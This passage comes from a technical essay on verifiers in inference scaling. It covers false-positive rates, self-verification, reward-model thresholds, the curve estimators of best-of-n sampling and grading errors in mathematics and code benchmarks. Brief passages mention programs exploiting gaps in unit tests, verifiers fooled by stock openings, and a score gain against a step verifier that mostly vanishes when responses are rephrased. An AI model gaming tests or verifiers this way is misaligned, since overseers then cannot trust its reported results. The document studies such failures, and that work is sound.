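| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 11.9% | 3.3% |

The stronger model's wrong answers are about 21 times as likely to pass verification as the weaker model's. But the odds that its answer is wrong before verification are 81 times lower, so a smaller share of its accepted answers are wrong. That share would be larger than the weaker model's only if the stronger model's false-positive rate were more than 81 times as high.

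With the same numbers, at most 88.1% of the weak model's submitted answers are correct, however many samples it draws, while the stronger model is right 90% of the time with one sample. This result depends on the assumed accuracy, since a weak model with p = 0.15 would reach 92%. Treating all problems as equally hard also makes the weak model look better than it is.

Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well and tend to write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. Iyengar's figures are evidence against this being the main reason that weaker models' accepted programs are more often wrong. The tests catch nearly all of a weak model's wrong programs, but it writes so many that the few that pass make up a larger share of its accepted programs.

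It is less clear why stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch, but the examples above suggest that the mistakes are subtler. A few simple tests will catch a program that crashes or misreads the task, but may miss one that fails only on an empty list. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found a similar pattern when it paired 15 language models acting as verifiers with 15 generators. The verifiers had more trouble spotting wrong answers from stronger generators, whose answers also contained fewer surface-level errors.

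### Verifiers that give scores

When a verifier gives each answer a score, a stronger model's wrong answers may seem to be accepted more often because of where the threshold is set. Iyengar had the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 answer 500 MATH problems and scored the answers with 19 reward models. With the same threshold for both versions, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19 reward models.

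He then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19 reward models, about what chance would give. The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher whether they were correct or wrong, so a higher threshold for that model removed the difference.

Unit tests allow no such adjustment, because a program either passes or fails. The shift matters when a system keeps a fixed threshold after switching generators, or when it pools candidates from two models and submits the highest-scoring one. It doesn't affect top-score selection among one model's samples, because raising every score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged.

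The evidence comes from one benchmark and one pair of models in the same family, so it doesn't show that every scoring verifier would behave this way. The judges in *Variation in Verification* also accepted more of the correct answers from stronger generators, which is consistent with a general shift towards leniency. But the decline in surface-level errors suggests that some wrong answers really are harder to detect, and changing the threshold won't help where the verifier can't tell them from correct ones.

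Iyengar advises measuring a verifier's error rates again whenever the generator changes. In self-verification, a new model replaces both the generator and the verifier, and its judgment may improve while its mistakes become more convincing. Its error rates on other models' answers may not apply to its own, because a model may accept its own wrong answers more readily, as *Verification Mirage* (2026) found on questions about medical images.

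## Can a false-positive rate be read off the curve?

Measuring a verifier's error rates requires labelled verdicts, but many papers publish only an accuracy curve. The curve is enough to recover both error rates for a single problem with accept/reject selection, but usually not for a whole benchmark, where the estimates can be several times too high or too low.

### One problem

The success formula gives the precision ceiling as c = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)). Solving for the error rates gives

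f/t = p(1 − c) / (c(1 − p)).

The plateau and the solve rate therefore determine only the ratio f/t. A judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 levels off at the same accuracy as one with t = 0.3 and f = 0.1. For the judge in the 100-answer example, p is 0.2 and the plateau is 0.429, so the ratio is (0.2 × 0.571) / (0.429 × 0.8), or 0.33.

We can separate the two rates by how fast accuracy approaches the plateau. Let s be the chance that the verifier accepts a candidate. After N samples, accuracy is c(1 − s)^N below the plateau, so each extra sample removes a fraction s of the remaining distance. In the example, accuracy is 18.0% with one sample and 28.4% with two. The distance to the plateau shrinks from 24.9 points to 14.4, a factor of 0.58, so s = 0.42. A fraction c × s = 0.18 of all candidates is accepted and correct. Dividing by p gives the true-positive rate, t = 0.18/0.2 = 0.9. The other accepted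 candidates, 0.42 − 0.18 = 0.24 of the total, are wrong, so the false-positive rate is f = 0.24/0.8 = 0.3.

This also works if the system submits its last candidate when the verifier rejects them all. That rule raises the start of the curve but doesn't change the fraction of the remaining distance to the plateau that each sample removes. Anyone running the system can also find s without an answer key by counting how many candidates the verifier accepts.

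The estimate is much less reliable on easy problems. With p = 0.2, misjudging the plateau by 3 points either way gives a ratio between 0.29 and 0.38. With p = 0.9, the same verifier levels off at 96.4%, and a 3-point error gives a ratio between 0.05 and 0.64. Few answers to an easy problem are wrong, so how often the verifier accepts them barely affects the curve.

### Many problems

Published curves are almost always averages over a benchmark. Suppose the model solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the judge has t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 on all of them.

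| | Easier half | Harder half | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Plateau | 0.964 | 0.250 | 0.607 |
| f/t from the formula | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

Applying the formula to the averages nearly doubles the ratio. Someone who knew that t was 0.9 would conclude that f was 0.58. This method overestimates the ratio whenever t is greater than f and the problems differ only in solve rate. In that case, the average of the problems' plateaus is lower than the plateau of a problem with the average solve rate, and using the formula this way treats the whole difference as verifier error.

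Problems the model never solves can distort the ratio even more. Suppose the model never solves 30% of problems, solves each of the others in half of its samples, and has a true f/t of only 0.01. The plateau is 69%, the average solve rate is 0.35, and the formula gives a ratio of 0.24. Here pass@k also levels off, at 70%, so comparing the two curves would reveal the error.

Differences in the false-positive rate have the opposite effect. Suppose that p = 0.2 and t = 0.9 on every problem, and that the verifier accepts every wrong answer on 30% of the problems and none on the rest. The average f is still 0.3, but the plateau is 76% instead of the 43% that a uniform rate would give, and applying the formula to that plateau gives f = 0.07. The public tests on CodeContests are a milder version of this case, since their false-positive rate is zero on most problems and high on a few. *Partially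 Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the rate as varying by instance instead of as a constant of the verifier.

On a single problem, each sample removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the plateau. On the averaged curve for the benchmark in the table, the second sample removes 60% of that distance, the third 45%, and later ones close to 36%. The changing fraction shows that the problems differ, but it doesn't show whether they differ in p, t or f.

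Separate data for each problem would fix the estimate. If the ratio r = f/t is the same for every problem, the only per-problem data needed are the solve rates, which anyone who has computed pass@k already has. The correct r makes the average of p/(p + (1 − p)r) over the problems equal the measured plateau. In the table's example, only r = 0.33 fits. If the ratio varies, the estimate requires a separate plateau or, more simply, labelled verdicts for each problem.

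The ratio probably does vary. In *Variation in Verification*, the true-positive rate of 15 verifier models was higher and more consistent on easier problems in all three domains tested, while the rate at which they rejected wrong answers did not vary systematically with difficulty. On GPQA, where Iyengar saw both rates vary with difficulty, the rank correlations were 0.54 for true positives and 0.65 for false positives.

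Ignoring this link gave poor predictions. Iyengar predicted how much accuracy on GPQA would rise with a majority of nine judge verdicts per answer instead of one. For 64 samples, the predicted gain was 10.0 points using pooled error rates and 4.6 points when averaging over the pilot problems, each with its own candidates and verdicts. The actual gain was 4.8 points. A more flexible model of the solve rates did not remove the error in the pooled prediction, so the pooled verifier rates were the likely cause.

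*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) ran into the same problem with training data. It studies a method that scores groups of eight answers to the same prompt and learns from the differences within each group, so a group is useless if all eight get the same score. This happened 6.3 to 6.5 times as often as expected if every prompt had the same pass rate. The paper does not attribute the excess to correlated verifier errors alone, because differences in difficulty between prompts would produce some of it even with a perfect verifier.

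### What a top-score curve reveals

With top-score selection, accuracy approaches the precision of the highest scores as n grows, so the formula gives f/t, the ratio of the false-positive rate to the true-positive rate, for those scores only. The three-score verifier described earlier had p = 0.2 and its accuracy fell to 20%, which gives f/t = 1, meaning that its top score does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. But when the verifier accepts middle scores as well, it passes 90% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones, so f/t is 0.17.

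The curve gives a false-positive rate, but only for the strictest threshold, which accepts only top scores. The speed of the fall shows how rare those scores are. Once nearly every set of samples contains at least a middle score, each extra sample removes 5% of the remaining distance to the final accuracy, because 5% of candidates get a top score. Four in five of those are wrong, so wrong answers with top scores make up 4% of all candidates. That is 5% of the wrong candidates, so the false-positive rate is 5%.

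Best-of-n accuracy can fall to a low level even if the verifier has a low false-positive rate at any sensible threshold. If a verifier gives its top score to 1% of wrong answers and to no correct ones, accuracy approaches zero as n grows, however well the verifier ranks the other answers. If it gives its top score only to a few correct answers, accuracy approaches 100%, even if the verifier would accept 60% of wrong answers at a lower threshold. So the decline that Cobbe and colleagues measured doesn't show how many wrong solutions their verifier would accept.

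### Estimating the curve from a pool

All of these calculations need an accurate curve. Researchers used to draw n answers, pick the highest-scored one, repeat this several times and average the results. Hosseini and colleagues introduced a formula that instead gives the exact average over every possible set of n answers from a fixed pool. This removes the variance from choosing sets, but a new pool would still give a somewhat different curve, even though they describe the estimate as having no variance.

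Their formula also assumes that no two candidates have the same score. Their own worked example shows why this matters. It has ten candidates, and the formula gives a best-of-4 accuracy of 143/210, or 68.1%. Two of the candidates have a score of 0.2, and the example lists the wrong one before the correct one. Listing the correct one first gives 71.0%. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, use a version that handles ties. In a pool of N answers, a group of d tied answers with b answers below it contributes its average correctness times

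(C(b + d, n) − C(b, n)) / C(N, n).

This gives 69.5%, midway between the two orderings. The problem is worse for marks out of ten, where many candidates can share the top mark. The order of candidates in a file could then noticeably shift the whole curve.

Estimates also become unreliable when n is close to the pool size, N. The highest-scored candidate in the pool is selected from every set that contains it, and a fraction n/N of all sets do. Hosseini and colleagues drew 128 candidates per problem and computed accuracy up to n = 64. At n = 64, the top candidate determines 50% of the estimate for a problem and the runner-up another 25%. At n = N, the estimate depends only on whether the top candidate is correct.

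Sarkar and Baichoo prove that, for one problem, the variance of the estimate is at most

n/(2eN) + (n/N)² + 1/N,

where e is about 2.718. For n = 200 and a pool of 1,000, this allows a standard error of up to 28 points on one problem. Averaging over 500 problems reduces it to about 1 point, but over 15 problems it could still be 7.

Drawing from the pool with replacement extends the curve past the pool size. Sarkar and Baichoo used pools of 100 answers per question, written by Llama 3.1 models for four benchmarks and scored by 19 to 27 reward models and other verifiers. The highest-scored answer in a pool appears in 47% of samples at n = 64 and in 92% at n = 256. At larger n, nearly every sample has the same winner, so the curve has to flatten whatever the verifier's error rates. A plateau well past the pool size is therefore not evidence of a precision ceiling. A small pool can also hide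 a late decline, because it may not contain the very rare wrong answers that score very high.

### Bands around the whole curve

People often use a curve to choose n after looking at every point. The highest of 64 noisy points is probably there partly by luck, which is the winner's curse again. An error bar on each point doesn't correct for this, so Sarkar and Baichoo construct a band that contains the true accuracy at every n simultaneously with 95% probability.

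Such bands require many answers. For 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, 64 answers per question (6,400 in total) give an unbiased estimate of the whole curve up to n = 64. Guaranteeing that every point is within 1/32, or about 3 percentage points, takes 192,000 answers if the sample size is fixed in advance.

Much of that computation goes toward averaging out differences between questions, which account for about three quarters of the variance in whether the selected answer is correct at n = 64. A benchmark is a fixed list of questions, so a procedure that visits each question equally often doesn't need to average out those differences. Sarkar and Baichoo's procedure draws two fresh sets of answers to every question in each step and measures the remaining variance directly from how often the two selected answers disagree. It also stops drawing long sets once it has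 settled the largest values of n.

On the MMLU-Pro questions, this took 79,133 answers, which cost $1.91 to generate. A formula for the number of answers needed, with coefficients fitted before the study, gave 78,656, though it also used the variance measured in a separate set of answers from the study. In tests on 217 stored pools where the exact curve was known, the bands contained it in all 3,255 runs. But when the required precision was 1/16 instead of 1/32, the procedure needed more answers than a rival method on all 185 pools in the main comparison.

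Ordinary bootstrap resampling, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing from the data, may be good enough for a rough picture of a curve. Sarkar and Baichoo report that a 95% bootstrap band missed the exact curve in 58 of 925 runs, or 6.3%, compared with the expected 5%.

The MMLU-Pro answers came from gpt-6-luna, and the verifier score was the model's own average log-probability per token. From n = 1 to n = 64, pass@k rose from 73.6% to 96.0%, while best-of-n accuracy rose only from 73.6% to 76.7%. Majority voting reached 78.7%. Noise does not explain the gap, since pass@64 was at least 12.5 points above best-of-64 accuracy in every repetition. But pass@k overstates the model's ability, because a multiple-choice question has only a few possible answers and 64 attempts can hit the right one by luck.

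If 76.7% were the plateau of an accept/reject system, the formula would give f/t = 0.85, meaning the verifier barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. But on 58 of the 100 questions, the model was right at least 98% of the time or wrong at least 98% of the time. Selection can hardly change the result on those questions, so the ratio is a poor measure of how well log-probability works on the other 42.

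In each of the 217 stored pools, accuracy at n = 64 was at most 1/32 below the best accuracy at any smaller n.

### Counting verdicts directly

The simplest way to get a false-positive rate is to measure the fraction of known wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Anyone with a labelled pool and a verdict on every candidate can do this, so estimating the rate from the curve is mainly useful to readers of other people's results.

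Counting false positives directly also takes fewer answers. For the judge in the 100-answer example, 1,000 labelled answers would include about 800 wrong ones, enough to estimate f to within about 3 points with 95% confidence. Measuring the plateau to within 3 points takes about 1,000 runs, which draw 2.4 candidates each on average, or around 2,400 in total, and gives only the ratio f/t.

Labelling one answer per problem still gives only a pooled false-positive rate. In the two-halves benchmark, 90% of the wrong answers come from the harder half, so the pooled rate mostly reflects those problems. Measuring how the rate varies from problem to problem takes several labelled answers for each, which is why Iyengar's pilot uses 8 to 64.

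A precise curve can also require very few labels. Sarkar and Baichoo's procedure labelled only 6,160 of its 79,133 answers, because it needs a correctness label only when an answer sets a new highest score. These labels don't show how the verifier treats the answers that never set one.

### Predicting large n from a pilot

The success formula can also predict the curve from measured rates. With a simulated verifier and a pilot of 32 samples per problem, Iyengar's predictions for up to 8,192 samples had an average error of 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for a power law. With real test suites, the advantage over the power law was less than a point.

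Other shortcuts did worse. A power law fitted to pass@k, which assumes a perfect verifier, was off by 6 to 24 points with real verifiers. Using each problem's uncorrected pilot rates gave an average error of 5.5 points on CodeContests with public tests, compared with 2.1 for the formula. One likely reason is that a problem with no correct answer in 32 attempts gets an estimated solve rate of zero, even though thousands of attempts might solve it.

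The predictions also depend on the choice of pilot. On some splits of the CodeContests problems into halves, true accuracy differed between the halves by 3 to 8 points, before any modelling error. Iyengar also treated 175 systems submitted to SWE-Bench Verified as repeated attempts and predicted pass@k for the whole group. When the pilot was small and included only the oldest systems, every method's prediction was far too low, because the later systems were much stronger.

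Choosing a good configuration is easier than predicting its accuracy. On MATH with the simulated verifier, the largest prediction error among the options averaged 11.1 points, yet the chosen option was only 0.54 points worse than the best. Most of the error was the same for every option and didn't affect their order. Pooled error rates can still lead to a bad choice. With 16 patches per issue on SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar's method set the acceptance threshold too strictly when it used pooled rates. Over all the patch counts tested, the pooled version was 2.4 points worse than the best thresholds, and the version with separate rates for each issue was 0.3 points worse.

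### When the answer key is wrong

Every method so far relies on correct labels. Most mathematics benchmarks compare only the final answer with a reference, so the grader can reject a correct answer, for example because of its format, or accept a correct final answer reached through faulty reasoning.

A grader that marks correct answers as wrong distorts the measured false-positive rate mainly on easy problems. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the grader marks 5% of the correct answers as wrong, 145 answers are labeled wrong instead of 100. The verifier accepts about 50 of them, so its false-positive rate appears to be about 35% instead of 10%. Inverting the curve gives the same 35%, because the grading errors also lower the measured plateau and solve rate.

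Rule-based graders do make such mistakes, more often on some types of answer than others. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* compares several graders with 5,556 human-checked labels. No grader was the most accurate for every type of answer, so a false-positive rate measured against one grader may partly reflect the mix of answer types in the benchmark.

Counting answers with faulty reasoning as correct distorts the plateau mainly on hard problems. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers to a hard problem have the correct final result, but only 10 of those have correct reasoning. A verifier that accepts all 20, along with 98 of the other 980, appears to have a precision of 17%. If only the 10 answers with correct reasoning count as correct, its true precision is 8.5%, while its false-positive rate rises only from 10% to 11%.

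Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, studied this second kind of error by having people read solutions step by step. A solution with the correct final answer counted as flawed if it skipped essential steps or contained a significant logical, calculation or conceptual error. They tested Llama models and mathematics-specialised Qwen models on problems from MATH, AIME and Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions. A 72-billion-parameter reward model selected the answers.

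Automatic and manual accuracy both generally rose with n, but the gap between them persisted, so drawing more samples did not remove the flawed solutions. With 256 samples per problem, the share of flawed solutions among those with the correct final answer was higher on harder benchmarks. On AIME, it was also higher for the general models than for the mathematical ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a higher share than a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, mainly because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

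Manual grading lowered pass@k more than best-of-n accuracy. On AIME, the gap between the two was large under the automatic grader and smaller under manual grading. Part of the oracle gap on such benchmarks therefore comes from grading against an answer key. On some problems where a selector seems to miss a correct candidate, none of the candidates was a sound solution.

The comparison covers at most 100 problems per benchmark, and Wang and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering. Their results also suggest that language models are poor substitutes for the human readers, since even GPT-4o did not reliably spot the flawed solutions when asked to check them.

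## Why do models accept their own wrong answers?

Language models that act as judges accept many wrong answers, whether or not they wrote the answers themselves. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, where training rewards a model for answers that a verifier accepts. In one of those studies, on 500 MATH problems, a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based program that compared final answers with the answer key accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. At the language model's rates, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 2.5, a little less than for the judge in the 100-answer example.

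Some judges reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. In another study, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. Some false positives have nothing to do with an answer's content. Single symbols and stock openings raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, but only to 14.6% for GPT-4o.

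Gupta and Joshi define model-based verifiers as judges that compare a response with a reference answer. Self-verification has no such reference, which should make it harder. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks. They accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject wrong ones, and they miss small errors in nearly correct solutions.

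### Self-verification compared with other verifiers

Lu and colleagues tested whether these errors get worse when a model judges its own answers. They used 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common sense and academic knowledge. They compared self-verification with same-family verification, in which a model judges answers from larger or smaller versions of itself, and with cross-family verification, in which it judges answers from other families. Most comparisons used 21 post-trained models, which had further training after learning to predict text, from four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

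Lu and colleagues' main measure, verifier gain, is the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy, so in self-verification it corresponds to the judgment advantage. They present it as the limit of what a system can gain by sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. To test this, they took the three smallest models from each post-trained family and ran all 144 pairings of solver and verifier, allowing the solver up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain correlated much more strongly with the measured improvement at ten attempts than at three, as expected for a limit.

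The correlation shows that verifier gain ranks pairs of models well, but not that it matches the size of the actual accuracy gain. On a mixed benchmark it can be too large, because easy problems weigh more heavily in pooled precision. On the earlier benchmark with solve rates of 90% on one half and 10% on the other, the judge's pooled precision is 75%, so verifier gain is 25 points, but accuracy levels off at 61%, a gain of 11 points. The test also included no model above 14 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the strongest models.

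Self-verification produced the smallest gains, same-family verification slightly larger ones and cross-family verification the largest. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges overall, but they did not gain more from judging themselves. This is in large part because they accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers and of those from models in the same family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

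Lu and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards accepting their own mistakes, and they advise against using strong reasoning models as their own verifiers. The comparison is not quite fair to self-verification, because a stronger judge always faces a stronger solver when it verifies itself, while all judges in the cross-family setting face much the same mix of strong and weak solvers. The cross-family average therefore shows which judges help a typical solver. Someone who already has the best available model needs to know which judge helps that model, and every other judge may be weaker than it.

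The family labels also treat some related models as unrelated. A Qwen2.5 model judging a DeepSeek model counts as cross-family, even though the DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its larger R1 model.

### Less room for improvement

A strong solver gains less from verification even if its judgment is no worse. The table shows this for a single problem, with a judge that accepts correct answers three times as often as wrong ones. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

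| Solver accuracy | 20 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 43 | 75 | 96 |
| Gain | 23 | 25 | 6 |
| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 29 | 50 | 64 |

The judge is equally good in every column, but the gain falls to 6 points for the strongest solver because it could gain at most 10. The small gains from self-verification for Qwen3 and DeepSeek are therefore partly due to their high accuracy.

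The results in the table appear to conflict with those of Song and colleagues, who found that self-verification becomes more useful as models grow. Using marks out of ten, they found that the relative gap rose steadily with the computing power used in a model's initial training. The relative gap is the gain divided by the distance to a perfect score, as in the table's last row. Lu and colleagues reply that this finding came from older model families, and that in their own data the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also gained more from judging themselves than Qwen3 and DeepSeek did.

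That reply omits that the two groups measured different things. Lu and colleagues report absolute gains, and Song and colleagues saw no similar trend in the absolute gap. If the judge's quality stays constant, the relative gap rises with accuracy while the absolute gap eventually shrinks, so both results can be true. Song and colleagues also used only base models.

Models do get better at judging answers as they scale, though. With nearly every method, the smallest models that Song and colleagues tested gained nothing from filtering their own answers. Larger verifiers gave larger gains when the generator was fixed, while larger generators gave smaller gains when the verifier was fixed. In self-verification, the same model fills both roles, so the generator and verifier grow together and the two effects work in opposite directions.

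### Mistakes that are harder to catch

Stronger models accept a larger share of their own wrong answers. Limited room for improvement can't explain this, because the false-positive rate doesn't depend on the number of wrong answers. It does depend on what they look like, and *Variation in Verification* found that wrong answers from stronger generators were harder to spot. The effect could be large.

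On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison included only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, with one wrong answer drawn per generator for each problem. The difference therefore doesn't come from the stronger model failing only on harder problems.

This judge accepted 83% of wrong answers even though it was not checking its own work. Such a judge is nearly useless. Even if it accepted every correct answer, only 55% of the answers it accepted would be correct on a problem that the solver gets right half the time, a gain of 5 points.

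The researchers attribute this leniency to stronger generators making fewer surface-level errors. To measure this, they had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic calculation or factual mistakes, and missing final answers. In the examples they examined by hand, a strong model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, leaving no surface-level error for a judge to notice.

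Being able to solve a problem isn't enough to recognize wrong answers to it. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their accuracy as judges, averaged over correct and wrong answers, differed by about 10 points.

A result with a fixed judge fits this account. On 181 fairly easy math problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. The weaker model made more mistakes, and GPT-4o could spot more of them.

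So the rising false-positive rate that Lu and colleagues found could come largely from stronger models making subtler mistakes that any judge would miss. Showing that a model is especially lenient with its own wrong answers would require comparing several judges on the same ones. *Verification Mirage* found such leniency on medical images. *Variation in Verification* had the pairings for this comparison, but its analysis orders them by strength.

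### Making the same mistake twice

A model may also accept a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when it checks. *Variation in Verification* found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results, even when their instructions only ask for an evaluation, so an error in a judge's own solution can lead to a wrong verdict. On the hard problems, GPT-4o's own solution contained an error in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judge in that study rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

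A judge's mistake can make it reject a correct answer, but if the candidate made the same mistake, the judge accepts a wrong answer. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time and judges each answer by solving the problem again and accepting a match, its precision depends on how its wrong answers are distributed.

| Who judges | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
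| Same model, which always makes the same mistake | 40% | 60% | 31% |
| Same model, whose mistakes are spread evenly over six answers | 40% | 10% | 73% |
| Another model, also right 40% of the time, which makes a different mistake | 40% | 0% | 100% |

In the top row, checking lowers the model's accuracy from 40% to 31%. Judging this way amounts to a vote with two ballots, so it fails on the same problems as majority voting. A second model helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's, and they may not differ much. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

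A judge is more likely to reach the same wrong answer as the solver when a question has few possible answers. On hard verbal reasoning problems, the judges in *Variation in Verification* did worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one, so it rejects every correct answer. If the judge and the solver choose at random between the two wrong options, they agree half the time, and the judge accepts half of the wrong answers. A model that judges its own answers doesn't choose at random, and if it keeps picking the same wrong option, it accepts nearly all of its wrong answers.

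Checking may not improve accuracy on factual questions. Song and colleagues tested four Qwen-2 models on trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The largest answered 41% correctly, but filtering changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model. Lu and colleagues also found smaller gains on knowledge questions than on AIME, GSM8K, Sudoku and 3SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula).

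Models don't always judge an answer by solving the problem again, however. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered one AIME problem correctly once in 200 attempts. If it had judged answers by re-solving, it would have accepted its most common wrong answer more than half of the time and the correct answer almost never. Instead, it scored the correct solution far higher than the wrong one, so it could recognise a solution that it almost never found unaided. This is one hand-picked problem, and the instructions asked Gemini to check each step in detail, but it shows that a wrong answer the model gives often can still fail its check.

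### A preference for familiar reasoning

Lu and colleagues instead favour the explanation that judges are more lenient towards solutions that resemble the ones they would write. They converted every solution from 12 of the post-trained models into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. They then measured the average similarity between each pair of models' solutions, for 24 same-family and 108 cross-family pairs. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own. Cross-family gains fell as similarity rose, while same-family gains were too small to show a strong correlation.

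This could again reflect the solvers rather than the judges, so the second version of the test is more informative. It replaces embeddings with the likelihood that each judge assigns to a solver's text, word by word. Some models write more predictable text than others, so Lu and colleagues subtracted each solver's average over all the judges. The remaining pattern comes mostly from differences between judges on the same solver's answers, so a solver's overall strength can explain little of it.

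The false-positive rate still rose with likelihood, with a slope of 0.459 across families and 0.238 within them. The slope for verifier gain was −0.183 across families. Within families, it was +0.043, which is slight evidence against the claim that similarity reduces the gain. Judges may also differ for reasons unrelated to similarity. For example, a judge that assigns high likelihood to most text might be more lenient with every model's answers.

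The similarity tests can't distinguish a preference for familiar reasoning from a shared mistake, because two solutions that go wrong at the same step are also similar. Lu and colleagues did not have the judges assess reworded versions of the same wrong answers, which would have isolated the effect of wording. Some evidence suggests that wording affects other kinds of verifier. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained a model against a verifier that scored individual reasoning steps, and 43% of the increase in score disappeared when they rephrased the model's responses.

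An unfamiliar judge is not always better, either. *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* reports that general reward models added only marginal gains to a model post-trained for particular reasoning tasks, which it attributes to a mismatch between the model's outputs and those familiar to the reward models. The paper also reports that training the model to solve problems and judge its solutions in a single process let it improve its results by verifying its own answers, without an external verifier. This suggests that a judge's familiarity with a type of solution can matter more than its difference from the solver.

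### Checking while solving

Models that reason at length may have checked their answers before submitting them. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions of all 21 post-trained models for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". They found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek families also gained least from judging themselves.

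When a model checks its answers while solving, a later check can help less even if the model's judgment is not at fault. In the 100-answer example, the judge accepts 18 correct answers and 24 wrong ones. Suppose a reasoning model runs this check while solving and submits only those 42 answers. A second, independent check with the same error rates would raise the share of correct answers from 43% to 69%. But if the model repeats its earlier verdicts, it accepts all 42 and the share stays at 43%. Its measured false-positive rate is then 100%, because the first check already removed every wrong answer the model could detect.

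The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest. It compares only four families, and the two that check more also solve more problems. A word like "wait" doesn't show that a real check followed, or that the check changed the answer.

Checking phrases alone are unlikely to explain this. Post-training improved solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3, but in both families it also raised the false-positive rate in self-verification and lowered the gain. Post-trained Qwen2.5 almost never uses checking phrases, so something else must have reduced its gain. Higher accuracy and mistakes that are harder to spot would both do so.

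Over the same training, both families became better at judging other families' answers, and Qwen3 improved the most. A general loss of judgment therefore does not explain the reduced gain from self-verification.

Judges that reason at length still accept convincing mistakes. *Variation in Verification* also tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as judges in their reasoning mode. They caught more errors on easy problems than on hard ones, which the other judges did not. But they too rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when the answers came from stronger models.

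## How much of a model's judgment advantage can selection extract?

On a single problem, accept/reject selection extracts nearly all of the judgment advantage within a few samples. In the 100-answer example, eight samples give 22 of the 23 points available from the judge. Drawing more samples cannot close the part of the oracle gap beyond those 23 points.

### The share extracted

The gain from selection is easier to interpret next to the gain that a perfect selector would achieve on the same candidates. Their ratio is the share extracted:

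share extracted = (best-of-n accuracy − p) / (pass@n − p).

A selector that picks at random has a share of 0%, a perfect one has a share of 100%, and one that does worse than random has a negative share. The table gives the figures for the example judge, with p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3.

| Samples (N) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over a single sample (points) | 8 | 18 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
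| Gain of a perfect selector (points) | 16 | 39 | 63 | 77 | 80 |
| Share extracted (%) | 53 | 46 | 35 | 30 | 29 |
| Gain as a percentage of the judgment advantage | 37 | 79 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

The share falls from 46% at four samples to 30% at sixteen because pass@N grows faster than accuracy. Accuracy still rises at every step, so the falling share is not a reason to draw fewer samples. The share's limit, 29%, is the relative gap that Song and colleagues use.

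A high share doesn't guarantee a large gain either. The next table applies the formula to four results from earlier sections.

| Model and benchmark | n | One sample | Submitted answer | Pass@n | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-S, Python problems | 100 | 37.7 | 44.5 | 77.5 | 6.8 | 17% |
| gpt-6-luna, MMLU-Pro | 64 | 73.6 | 76.7 | 96.0 | 3.1 | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, MATH | 200 | 85.2 | 93.4 | 99.0 | 8.2 | 59% |
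| Gemini 1.5 Pro, AIME 2024 | 200 | 6.7 | 53.3 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 70% |

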